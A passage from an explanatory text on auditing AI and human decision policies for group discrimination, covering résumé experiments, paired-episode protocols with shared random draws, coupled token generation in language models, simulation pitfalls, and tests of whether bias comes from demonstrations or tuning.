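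Bohren, Hull and Imas replaced this experiment with two new ones in the 2024 version of *Systemic Discrimination*, and both also appear in the published article (2025). In one, they sent applications to car-industry employers. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with White names and 13.2% of those with Black names got a callback. With one previous job on the résumé, the rates were 31% and 27%. They sent only about 1,000 applications in all, so the four-point gap among experienced applicants could easily be due to chance.

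The researchers combined these rates with data on local vacancies and on how often callbacks led to job offers. This let them estimate how unequal treatment of inexperienced applicants would affect the next round of hiring. In a town with a typical number of vacancies, the direct gap in that round was only about half the total gap.

Earlier discrimination contributed less when there were very few vacancies, because hardly anyone gained experience, and when there were very many, because nearly everyone eventually did. For a policy, too, an early difference may matter less if the episode offers many later chances to make up for it.

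The other new experiment is closer to an audit of a learned policy, because a language model made the first decision. Bohren and colleagues gave the model identical résumés under male and female names and asked it to write recommendation letters. The letters differed in familiar ways, with one describing a man as "self-driven" and another describing a woman as "diligent". Then 296 managers with experience hiring for scientific and technical jobs rated candidates from a résumé and a letter.

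Men with letters written for men scored 28.6% of a standard deviation higher on hiring likelihood than women with letters written for women, and managers expected to pay the men 21% more. When the women had the men's letters, with only the names and pronouns changed, the differences were small and insignificant, and the expected wage was slightly higher for women. Nearly all of the estimated gap came from the wording of the letters.

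The researchers scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and standing out, which earlier research had linked to gender. Controlling for these scores barely reduced the differences in ratings and wages. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a checklist of suspicious words can capture what carries over from an earlier decision. It is safer to give the later decision-maker the actual letters.

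### Starting a policy from another group's history

Iterated audits have tested human managers, but an auditor could adapt the method to test a policy. The auditor would run the policy on the same starting cases under both group signals and save each history just before the decision of interest. The auditor would then run the policy onward from each saved history twice, once with the original signal and once with the other.

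This gives four combinations, whereas Bohren and colleagues used three. The extra one matters if the policy responds to the group signal differently after different histories. Suppose again that the policy interviews 80% of group A and 60% of group B. This time, it advances 50% of interviewed applicants from group A and 55% from group B. Without an interview, it advances 20% from group A and 10% from group B. The percentages of applicants who advance are then:

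| | Policy continues with signal A | Policy continues with signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Histories from group A (80% interviewed) | 44% | 46% |
| Histories from group B (60% interviewed) | 38% | 37% |

The total effect is seven points, the difference between the two groups' ordinary results of 44% and 37%. The average per-step effect of the decision to advance is the difference within a row. With group A's histories, the policy favours group B by two points, but with group B's histories it favours group A by one point. Both results are correct, so an auditor who used only one set of histories could report an advantage for either group.

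The columns show what the interview decision contributes. If the policy continues with signal B, group A's histories lead to a success rate nine points higher than group B's. If it continues with signal A, the difference is six points. The seven-point total can therefore be split as nine minus two or as six plus one. Bohren and colleagues derive both splits and a third that averages them.

Real decisions can depend on history in this way. For *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) posted content on an online platform from accounts that differed in gender and in the evaluations they had received. Women's posts did worse than men's when the accounts had no earlier evaluations, but better after a series of positive ones. An average over all the accounts would therefore suggest discrimination against women if most of the accounts were new, and against men if most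 were well rated.

Which histories to use depends on what the auditor wants to know. Group B's own histories show how the policy treats group B in the situations that group's members face. The auditor can also use them to predict what would happen if an engineer changed only the decision to advance, so that it treated group B as it treats group A. Group B's success rate would rise from 37% to 38%, and the total gap would fall from seven points to six.

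If the engineer instead equalised only the interviews, group B would have group A's histories, and the policy would advance 46% of group B. The gap would reverse, leaving group B two points ahead. An engineer who saw only the original seven-point gap would not expect this.

Some combinations of group and history may never occur in practice. If a policy never interviews borderline applicants from group B, an auditor can still feed it a record of such an interview and see what it does next. The result may reveal something about the policy, but no real applicant will face that situation unless the interview rule changes. The auditor should therefore report how often each group reaches the tested histories in practice.

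### Which effect answers the question

The total effect usually matters most to the people affected. A pedestrian wants to know whether the car will let her cross, and she has little reason to care whether it treated her unfairly at 40 metres or at 20. If an audit can measure only one quantity, and the policy controls the whole episode, the audit should normally measure the total effect.

Per-step effects show which decisions to correct. In the first example, retraining the decision to advance would achieve nothing, because that decision was already even-handed. Per-step effects can also reveal unequal decisions whose effects cancel out in the total.

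The distinction also affects who is responsible. Suppose that in the first example, one company's software decided whom to interview and another's decided whom to advance. The total gap would still be six points, but the second company's policy would treat identical files identically. Its preference for applicants with interviews would look more like disparate impact than disparate treatment. If a single policy made both decisions, its own disparate treatment would account for all six points.

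The US Supreme Court dealt with a human version of this problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which Bohren and colleagues discuss. A company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule treated Black and white employees with the same education alike, so a per-step test would have found no difference in treatment. But discrimination in schooling had left fewer Black employees with diplomas, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. The Court found the requirement discriminatory.

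Per-step effects also more closely match how a cloned policy learns from the demonstrators' own histories, one decision at a time. A policy could copy each of those decisions well and still have a different total effect from the demonstrators if its own actions lead to histories that were rare or absent in the demonstrations. An auditor comparing the policy with its demonstrators therefore has to test it on their histories as well as its own.

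## Running paired episodes: resets, shared randomness and interference

When a policy makes a single decision, an auditor can check that a pair is properly matched by comparing two text files. An episode is harder to control because the policy may draw hundreds of random numbers, other people may respond to its actions, and one member of the pair may use up something the other needs.

### A protocol for one pair

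No published audit seems to follow all of these steps, but each removes a way for the two runs to differ by accident.

1. Save the starting state. In a driving simulator, this means the position and speed of everything in the scene, the light and the weather. For a hiring policy, it means the application, the version of the policy, the date and any database the policy can search.
2. Set the group signal everywhere it appears, and change nothing else.
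3. Clear the policy's memory, including any stored notes about earlier cases.
4. Run the episode to its end and record every random draw.
5. Restore the saved state, clear the memory again, switch the signal, and run the second member with the same draws. Choose at random which member goes first.
6. Log the first step at which the policy's actions differ.
7. Record the outcome, together with process measures such as waiting time, the number of questions the policy asked and the information it requested.

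Process measures can reveal a gap even when the outcomes match. For example, a hiring policy might approve an applicant under both names, but ask for two documents under one name and five under the other. If the policy asks the same question under both names, it should get the same answer. The auditor can ensure this by taking answers from a fixed list of facts about the applicant.

Two paired episodes have identical histories, apart from the group signal, until they first diverge. If the reset was complete and both episodes used the same random draws, only the group signal can have caused that first difference. Later differences may just be consequences of the first. An auditor can find where unequal treatment begins by counting the first divergences at each step and noting which group got the better treatment.

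As with single decisions, the auditor should also run some episodes twice with the same signal to measure the noise. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that merely repeating a run in *AETHER*, a driving simulator built from recorded traffic, changed whether the car crashed in 5% of episodes for one driving model and 6% for another.

### Sharing the random draws

Suppose a policy approves each member of a pair with 50% probability. If the two runs use independent draws, half of all pairs will be discordant, even though the group signal has no effect. *Shared randomness* means using the same random draws for both members, so that chance does not make their decisions differ. The computer draws one number between 0 and 1 and approves a member if the number is below that member's approval probability. If the probabilities are equal, the two members always get the same decision.

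Suppose the policy approves the White member 60% of the time and the Black member 45% of the time. With a shared draw, the policy approves both when the draw is below 0.45, only the White member when it is between 0.45 and 0.60, and neither when it is above 0.60.

| | Independent draws | Shared draw |
|---|---|---|
| Only the White member approved | 33% | 15% |
| Only the Black member approved | 18% | 0% |
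| Discordant pairs | 51% | 15% |
| Audited gap | 15 points | 15 points |

The gap is the same with independent or shared draws, but sharing them removes most of the noise around it. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting this gap takes about 176 pairs with independent draws and 50 with shared ones. Sharing draws helps more when the gap is small. If the approval rates are 50% and 48%, detection takes about 9,800 pairs with independent draws and 390 with shared ones.

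Sharing draws also makes the share of discordant pairs more informative. Suppose a policy's approval rate is ten percentage points higher for White names on half of the files and ten points higher for Black names on the other half. The average gap is zero, but with a shared draw 10% of pairs would be discordant, compared with none if there were no group effect. With independent draws and approval rates near 50%, about half of the pairs would be discordant whether or not there was a group effect.

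An auditor should still report the gap rather than how often each side did better. In the table, under the same policy, the White member wins almost twice as often as the Black member with independent draws, and the Black member never wins with shared draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) derives these formulas for comparisons between two language models. It also shows that the ranking of three models by how often each wins can change with whether they share draws.

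Shared draws are most useful in longer episodes, where nobody can read the probability of the final outcome directly.

### When a common seed falls out of step

A random number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called a *seed*. The obvious way to share randomness is to give both runs the same seed, but Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show that this works only while both runs use the same number of draws. Their example is a simulated epidemic, but a hiring policy would have the same problem:

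| Draw | Member who gets an interview | Member who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First | Whether to interview | Whether to interview |
| Second | Which question to ask | Whether to advance |
| Third | Whether to advance | – |

The decision to advance now depends on the third draw for one member and the second for the other. Each run is still a fair sample of the policy's behaviour, so the average gap over many pairs is still correct. But the two members no longer use the same draw for the same decision, so the pairing stops reducing noise.

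The remedy is to calculate each draw from the seed and a label for the event, such as "application 212, decision to advance", instead of taking the next number in the sequence. An extra question then has no effect on later draws. The label must leave out the group signal, or the two members will get different draws from the start. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) found that aligning draws this way helped most in small simulated populations, but still helped with 10,000 people.

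Buffalo and colleagues suggest a check based on a placebo. A simulated vaccine with no effect should leave an epidemic unchanged, but when runs with and without it share a seed, it can change who gets infected because the program makes an extra random draw for each vaccinated person. An auditor can run one member of a pair twice with the same seed, adding a meaningless draw to the second run. If the outcome changes, the random number each event receives depends on the order of the draws. Repeating the run without the extra draw would not reveal this, because both runs would make the same draws in the same order.

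Using labels also requires the auditor to decide which events in the two runs count as the same. If a patient sees a different nurse in each run, Buffalo and colleagues explain that the modeller can tie the patient's random draw to the appointment or to that patient and nurse together, and that no program can make this choice automatically. Similarly, if a car slows for the pedestrian in only one run, it reaches the point 20 metres from the crossing later in that run, so the auditor could match draws by time or by distance. The choice affects which pairs of runs are discordant, but not the average gap.

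### Coupled sampling in language models

A language model normally makes a random choice for every token it writes, and an interview may contain thousands of tokens. In *coupled token generation*, two runs share these choices, usually through the *Gumbel-max* method. For each possible token $v$, the sampler adds a random amount $g_v$ to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_v$, and then picks the token with the highest total:

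$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v\,[\log p_v + g_v].$$

The random amounts come from the Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Suppose the draws are 0.1 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", and each is added to the natural log of the token's probability. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% under a White name, the totals are −0.41 for "yes" and −0.52 for "no", so it answers "yes". If the probability of "yes" is 45% under a Black name, the totals are −0.70 for "yes" and −0.20 for "no", so it answers "no" with the same draws.

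Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare two versions of a model by up to 75%. The reduction was 40% for two less similar models on one set of questions, and almost zero for very different models. Coupling should work well in an audit, which compares a model with itself on nearly identical inputs, but the researchers did not test this.

Even a small change can eventually make two coupled runs diverge. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had a model write a story about a captain named Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and generated the story again with the same random draws. The stories matched for a sentence or so and then diverged, with Lyra ending up alone and Maeve reunited with her lost love.

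Chatzi and colleagues then used the method to look for bias in 114 fictional census records written by Llama 3 8B. They changed each person's sex and replayed the same random draws, once with details such as occupation and number of children held fixed and once with the model free to rewrite them. Either way, most people's incomes stayed the same or changed in men's favour. Comparing medians would not have shown this, because men and women had the same median income in the original records. Incomes varied more when the model could rewrite the other details, presumably because each rewritten detail gave the runs another chance to diverge.

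Matching draws by their position in the text has the same weakness as using a common seed. If the model repeats the applicant's name, and one name takes two more tokens than the other, every later word gets a different draw from the matching word in the other episode. Starting a newly labelled sequence of draws for each message or decision confines the problem to that message or decision.

Coupling requires control of the sampler or access to the model's token probabilities. An auditor who sees only finished answers has to use independent draws and more pairs. An auditor who has the model and an old transcript can reconstruct random draws that would have produced the transcript, then replay them with a different name in the prompt. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the reconstruction method.

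### What a replay can prove about one applicant

The average gap does not depend on how the auditor pairs the draws, but a claim about what would have happened to a particular applicant does. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed the Gumbel-max approach to compare treatment policies for simulated sepsis patients, and gave an abstract example of the problem. With hiring outcomes added, it looks like this:

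| | Reject | Hold | Interview | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Second name | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose the policy puts an applicant on hold under the first name. One sampler might lay the four outcomes along a line from 0 to 1, in the table's order, and choose the one where a random number falls. The number that led to "hold" under the first name then leads to "interview" under the second. With a second sampler that puts "offer" before "interview" on the line, the same number leads to an offer. Both samplers produce every percentage in the table, so we can't tell from outcome frequencies which one describes the applicant's case.

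The first answer is also odd, because the second name makes an interview less likely and leaves the probability of a hold unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers by assuming *counterfactual stability*, which lets an outcome change to another only if the new outcome has become more likely relative to the original outcome. Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this condition and, with only two outcomes, gives the same result as the simple shared draw.

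Many deployed models sample only from the most likely tokens, so the condition may fail for them. Chatzi and colleagues found that replayed draws still produced text closer to the original than fresh draws did. An auditor can accurately report that, with the same draws, a policy rejected an application under one name and accepted it under another. The claim that the deployed system would have given the applicant the job is stronger, and it depends on how that system samples.

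### Replayed traffic and simulated people

An episode usually involves people as well as the policy. In *log replay*, they repeat their recorded actions whatever the policy does. In interactive simulation, a model generates their responses to the policy.

Log replay is realistic and repeatable as long as the policy behaves like the original driver. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses it for testing because, with responsive traffic, the results would depend on the simulator's accuracy as well as the policy's performance. *DriveE2E* (2025) also replays real traffic but generates new camera images as the tested car moves.

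Replaying recorded traffic becomes unrealistic when the tested car departs from its recorded path, because the other vehicles don't react. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenarios in which a car's new path would force others to react. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, at least one hit the car in 83% of scenarios. Li and colleagues ran 656 episodes with both replayed and responsive traffic. Collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replay, nearly all of them rear-end collisions, to 9 with responsive traffic. Collisions that were the car's fault rose from 113 to 139, a change that could be due to chance.

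In a paired audit, these false collisions could be more common for one group than the other. Suppose the original driver drove past a pedestrian, and the tested car brakes if the pedestrian is White but not if the pedestrian is Black. The replayed car behind will then hit the tested car only in the White pedestrian's episode. An auditor who counted collisions would conclude that the policy did worse with White pedestrians, even though it braked only for them. A replayed pedestrian also steps out at the recorded moment whether or not the car yields, so waiting time can't differ between the two episodes.

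Interactive simulation avoids these problems. In *AETHER*, a simulated pedestrian decides when to cross based on factors including the gap to the nearest car, whether that car is yielding and how long the pedestrian has waited. If both pedestrians in a pair follow the same rule, any difference in their waiting times must come from the car. But real pedestrians may not all follow the same rule, and the audit would then miss part of the difference in waiting time that they experience.

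The simulator itself can also cause a gap between groups. *RECAST* (2026) found that a driving model's results changed with the method the simulator used to draw another vehicle. If a simulator draws darker-skinned pedestrians less accurately, the resulting gap could look like racial bias in the driving model.

Language models that play customers or applicants may also be poor substitutes for real people. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people and simulated users asked a shopping assistant for help with the same tasks. The simulated users asked more questions and were more polite than the real ones. They also matched some groups less closely than others. The assistant's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with speakers of Standard American English by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels, and from its rate with speakers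 of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) by 20.3 points. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers, a disparity that a test with only generic simulated users would have missed.

*SAGE* (2025) warns that simulators given minority attributes may produce stereotypes, so telling the simulator which group to play may not help. If a simulated applicant gives vaguer answers when told that her name is Lakisha, the policy may reject her for the vague answers. To measure only the policy's treatment, the auditor can show the group signal to the policy but not to the simulator. The auditor can also run the same episodes with a simple policy that cannot see the signal, in which case any remaining gap between groups must come from the simulator.

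### Why long episodes tend to be noisier

Buffalo and colleagues give the standard formula for the variance of an average difference over $M$ paired runs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(Y_A) + \mathrm{Var}(Y_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B)\Big).$$

Pairing helps because the two outcomes have positive covariance: they tend to rise and fall together. Longer episodes usually weaken this link by giving the runs more chances to diverge. If the outcome accumulates over time, as waiting time does, each extra step can also increase the variance of each run.

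Suppose the group signal has no effect, but at every step something uncontrolled has a 2% chance of separating the two runs. Once separated, each succeeds half the time, independently of the other. About 9% of pairs will be discordant after ten steps, and 32% after fifty. With this much noise, detecting a five-point gap in success rates takes about 285 pairs of the shorter episodes or 1,000 of the longer ones.

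The gap can also grow with episode length, so an auditor should not always prefer short episodes. In the earlier example of ten screening questions, the accumulated gap was much easier to detect than the gap at any single question. But an auditor gains little by continuing an episode after the outcome of interest is settled. To study a late decision, the auditor can also start from saved histories, which avoids the noise from earlier steps.

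### When one member affects the other

Even when both episodes use the same random draws, a comparison can fail if the policy's treatment of one member of a pair affects its treatment of the other, which statisticians call *interference*. For example, a hiring policy with persistent memory might reject the second application as a duplicate because it is nearly identical to the first. Randomising the order prevents this from consistently favouring one group, but removing the effect requires resetting the policy between applications.

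Experiments on employers have the same problem, because one employer often receives several fictional applications. Phillips (2019), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities are Present?*, found that applicants got more callbacks when the other fictional applicants for the same job were stronger. An employer may judge the whole pool by a few of its members and give up on a pool that looks weak, which could outweigh the added competition from a strong rival.

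Spillovers of this kind make a paired experiment understate discrimination. When an employer receives two White names and two Black names, each Black applicant competes with two White names and one Black name, while each White applicant competes with one White name and two Black names. If the employer sees White applicants as stronger, the Black applicants benefit from their company. Let $\beta$ be the effect of an applicant's own name and $\delta\beta$ the effect of giving that name to one rival instead. The experiment then measures

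$$\beta - \delta\beta,$$

which is smaller than the direct effect when $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.

Phillips (2017), a draft of the same work, pools seven experiments from four countries that had randomised some other feature independently for each application, such as the applicant's address. Improving an applicant's own feature by one standard deviation raised that applicant's callback rate by 2.0 percentage points, and improving the other applicants' feature by the same amount raised it by 0.7. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the draft estimates that correcting for this spillover would increase the racial gap from 3.1 to 5.0 points. In the published version, the correction raises measured discrimination by 30% on average.

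The pooled data give fairly strong evidence of spillovers, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Phillips had to assume that names spill over in the same proportion as addresses and other features. Researchers cannot check this assumption with a paired experiment, because it always balances the names. They can avoid the problem in future experiments by sending one application per job or choosing each applicant's group independently.

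An auditor of software can usually avoid interference between the members of a pair by resetting the policy between them. Resetting isn't enough if the policy ranks applicants or allocates something scarce. Suppose two patients who differ only in race need the last bed. One of them must go without, so the pair will be discordant even if the policy chooses at random. If the policy always breaks ties in favour of the White patient, a test of such pairs will show a gap of 100 percentage points, even if the preference has no effect when beds are plentiful.

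The solution is to make two copies of the whole queue, with the same other patients in both, and place one member of the pair in each. The two members then compete with the same patients but never with each other.

### Twins in a triage simulation

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulates a disaster in which patients arrive over time and GPT-4o-mini decides who gets a hospital bed. Every patient has a twin with the same injuries and story who differs in one attribute, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. In one condition, a single call to the model assesses the patient, allocates the bed and audits the decision. In the other, four assessors, three allocators and two auditors handle these stages in separate calls.

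Arslan also varied the number of beds (five or eight, with used beds slowly becoming available again), the patients' arrival rate and the number of decisions the auditors could review. The experiment had 192 episodes and 2,304 pairs of twins. Twins got different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs with the single call and 6.1% with the nine agents. The difference of 0.8 percentage points has an interval from −1.2 to 2.8, so splitting the decision had no clear effect.

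These percentages, which Arslan calls bias rates, could also reflect competition for beds. About twelve pairs in each episode drew on one stock of beds, so one twin could miss out because the other, or anyone else, had just taken the last bed. The model's answers may also vary by chance. Arslan argues that only the differing attribute could explain a different outcome, which would be true if the twins had gone through separate copies of the same episode with the same random draws.

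The rates count every discordant pair regardless of which twin did better, so we can't tell from them whether the model favoured any group. Arslan also reports no baseline with truly identical twins. Without one, a discordant share of 6% or 7% could be mostly bias or could be what a fair but slightly random policy produces when beds run short. The 2,304 pairs are also not independent, because pairs in the same episode competed for the same beds.

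The other main finding is that the nine-agent system flagged none of the decisions in 30% of discordant pairs. This figure was 18.4% when the auditors could review every decision and 43.8% when they could review only one per time step. Under that limit, they reviewed 65.6% of the relevant cases instead of all of them, but they were about as likely to object to the cases they did review. When Arslan put riskier-looking decisions at the front of the queue, the share they reviewed rose to 91.7%.

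Overloaded auditors plausibly miss cases mainly because they never reach them, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with auditors reviewing 21 of 32 cases with the original queue and 22 of 24 with the reordered one. Some of the "missed" bias may also have been chance or competition for beds, in which case an auditor who raised no objection may have been right.

Repeating the experiment with separate copies of each queue would require two full episodes for every pair, instead of one episode for twelve pairs. A less demanding option is to drop the twins, assign each patient's group independently at random, and compare average outcomes across many episodes. This loses the precision of pairing, but no patient would compete with a twin, and the result would show which group the policy favours.

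## Testing whether a measured gap came from the demonstrations

A paired test can show that a policy treats groups differently, but it can't show where the policy learned this. A hiring policy built on a language model may have learned the difference from the text it first trained on, from recruiters' recorded decisions, or from later training on people's preferences. It may also be using names as a stand-in for information that the recruiters had and the policy lacks.

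*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), a paper on agents that learn from an expert, warns that agents using human supervision "will inevitably reproduce" human biases. It offers no experiment for this claim, and "inevitably" is too strong, because a gap can disappear if the policy can't detect the group signal or if its decoding rule hides the difference. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the particular policy. The weakest evidence is that its gap resembles a human one. Comparing the policy before and after a stage of training is more informative, and the most convincing test is to change the demonstrations and retrain the policy.

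### Driving models that resemble biased drivers

Yoldas and colleagues published a benchmark called FairYield in September 2026 to test whether language models share the biases of human drivers, such as those found in the Portland crosswalk experiment. They selected 3,346 street images in which a lone pedestrian near the car went on to cross, and had a model describe each scene. They then removed any mention of gender and dropped scenes whose wording implied that the car had to stop, which left 3,157. They added to each description the pedestrian's gender, ethnicity, religion, disability, age, skin tone or wealth, and recorded whether each of four models would stop the car.

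| Model | Typical stopping rate | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | About 70% | 10% for paralysed pedestrians; 61% for women, against 92% when the text gave no gender |
| Llama-3.1 | Almost 100% | 95% for paralysed pedestrians, at least 99.6% for every other disability label |
| Mistral | Almost 100% | Lower for several disability and age labels; 98% for women, 97% for men |
| GPT-4o | Almost 100% | About half a point lower for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones |

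Because these sets are matched, they are good evidence that the added words changed the decisions. But the result for paralysed pedestrians is hard to interpret. Each description has somebody setting out to cross the road, and saying that this person is paralysed may contradict that. A model might then respond as if nobody were about to cross.

Photographs are harder to match than text, so Yoldas and colleagues used a different method, the *self-consistency test*, for models that take images as input. They first ask the model whether the pedestrian intends to cross, and whether stopping is both necessary and sufficient for a safe crossing. If it answers yes to both questions, they ask in separate prompts whether the car should stop and which group the pedestrian probably belongs to. They then compare stopping rates between the predicted groups.

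Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as having fair white skin and for none of those it classified as having very dark skin. SPHINX stopped for 20% of those it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. LLaVA-NeXT stopped half the time for pedestrians it classified as Indian, and less than 4% of the time for most other groups. GPT-4o refused to classify pedestrians in this way, so the researchers left it out.

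The image test doesn't use matched pairs, so it can find a gap even if skin colour had no effect on the decision. This would happen if a model guessed "dark skin" more often when a pedestrian stood in shadow and also stopped less often for anyone in shadow. Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that scene context may influence this test and consider it less robust than the text version.

Yoldas and colleagues point out that the result for Qwen-2.5-VL is consistent with the racial bias of American drivers. The result is a reason to worry about using such a model in a car, but it is poor evidence that the model inherited anything from drivers. These are general-purpose models, and the researchers did not train them on recorded driving, so there is no known set of driving demonstrations to trace the gap to. Poor perception of people with dark skin could produce the same result. With this many models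 and groups, some gaps will match a human bias by coincidence, while others, like SPHINX's, go the other way. The researchers leave the root causes to future work.

### Hiring models that do and don't resemble employers

In the June 2026 audit of fourteen language models by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Kline and colleagues found almost the same adjusted gap, 2.1 points, in large US employers. This match also calls for caution, because it does not by itself show that the model absorbed employers' habits.

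But the match depends on how the gap is measured. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted about a quarter of theirs. As a share of the callback rate for Black applicants, the model's gap was about 2% and the employers' was 9%.

None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. After a correction for multiple tests, seven significantly favoured Black names, by 0.61 points (GPT-4o-mini) to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Two others leaned the same way, but their gaps were not significant after the correction, and the remaining four showed no clear gap. The gender results were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women. All of these models presumably learned from large amounts of human writing, so general exposure to human prejudice doesn't determine the direction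 of a model's gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, with gaps of +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But the researchers tested only finished models, so this remains a hypothesis. Their panel also includes just one model from 2023, and models from the same year and company can differ a lot. For example, Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of only −0.16 points, though Meta released it four months after Llama-3.1-8B.

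A better comparison is with the people whose decisions the policy learned from. If they treated the groups alike, the policy had no unequal treatment to inherit from them. Isley and colleagues did this for their admissions model, which favoured women even when trained on unaltered scores. They compared the scores that people had given real men and women, adjusting for the 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant. The men scored 0.17 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.41. Since the difference in human scores was small and in the opposite direction, the model probably did not inherit its preference for women from the scorers. This assumes that the 396 measures cover everything the scorers properly took into account.

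An auditor who can still reach the demonstrators could avoid that assumption by sending them matched pairs. But even if the demonstrators and the policy have the same gap, the policy might have had it before learning from them.

### Before and after tuning

An auditor can check for that by testing earlier versions of the same model. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this for hiring in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They tested 29 language models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidate profiles from public labour statistics and turned them into résumés. Each résumé had eight versions, one for each combination of gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and disability (reported or not).

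Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The candidates in a comparison had different qualifications, so these were not matched pairs. Wang and colleagues separated the influences with a regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \sum_d \beta_d\,(d_i - d_j) + \delta\cdot(x_i - x_j) + \lambda\,(p_i - p_j).$$

Here $d$ stands for each demographic attribute, $x$ for the candidates' qualifications and $p$ for the order in which they appeared. The weight $\beta_d$ is the advantage or penalty for having an attribute when everything else is equal.

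The most useful part of the experiment is a comparison of ten pairs of models. One member of each pair is a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. The other is a tuned version, which the developer has trained further to follow instructions and behave as people want. The published weights imply the following choices between candidates who differ in just one respect:

| Candidate with the advantage or penalty | Chosen by base models | Chosen by tuned models | Tuning multiplied the weight by |
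|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | 50.6% | 53.2% | 5.0 |
| Black rather than White | 50.5% | 52.4% | 5.1 |
| Disabled rather than non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 50.5% | 52.4% | 4.5 |

Tuning increased the advantages of female and Black candidates and the penalty on disabled candidates. The two models in each pair share an architecture and, in most cases, a starting point, so this is good evidence that tuning changed how the models choose.

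The last row suggests that much of the change came from the models responding more strongly to everything, not just to demographics. The base models chose almost at random, and tuning multiplied their weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. Lowering a model's temperature would have a similar effect, enlarging every weight by the same factor without teaching the model anything new about any group. The weights on gender and race grew slightly more than those on qualifications, but the base models' weights are too uncertain to rule out that they grew by the same factor. The penalty for disability grew by less. It was equivalent to about 1.6 years of education in the base models and 0.9 years in the tuned ones, so tuning made the outcome worse for disabled candidates while making disability matter less relative to qualifications.

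The results also show that a model's resemblance to human employers can mislead an auditor. Wang and colleagues compared their twenty tuned models with a summary of 169 correspondence experiments on people. Human employers slightly favour women and penalise Black and disabled applicants. The tuned models favour women more strongly, penalise disability much less and favour Black candidates. An auditor relying on resemblance might suspect that the models inherited their treatment of women and disabled people from humans, but not their treatment of Black people, even though tuning enlarged all three effects.

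### What "tuning" includes

Comparing a model before and after tuning can't show that the demonstrations caused a gap, because tuning usually has several parts. Developers may fine-tune the model on example answers, then train it on rankings of its outputs, and then use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If a gap appears between the base model and the finished one, any of these parts could be responsible, and one could have widened the gap while another narrowed it.

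Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample whose data are fully public. They used language models to classify 110,295 safety-related examples from the roughly 2.15 million used for fine-tuning. Disability came up in 4.6% of these safety examples, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race.

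This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding examples about disability and retraining the model. It also describes a different process from inheritance. The safety examples mostly teach a model how to handle harmful requests and do not record hiring decisions. If they caused the disability penalty, the model generalised from what its examples left out rather than copying people who had rejected disabled applicants.

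A developer who saves the model after every training stage can narrow down where a gap arose by running the same matched pairs on each version. Suppose the gap in favour of White applicants is −3 points in the starting model, +5 after it learns from recruiters' decisions and +1 after preference training. These results would show that the unequal treatment appeared during fine-tuning on demonstrations and that later training hid most of it. But the eight-point rise could still have causes other than the recruiters' treatment of Black applicants. Fine-tuning may have made the model more decisive, or the name may have become a proxy for something the recruiters saw.

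### Swapping data between models

Another approach is to combine different starting models with different tuning data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They trained each of the four combinations with three random *seeds*, which determine things like the order of the examples and the initial values of any new parameters.

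The models' patterns of bias grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data. On a standard measure of how well clusters separate, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap heavily. Itzhak and colleagues found the same ordering in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that others had fine-tuned.

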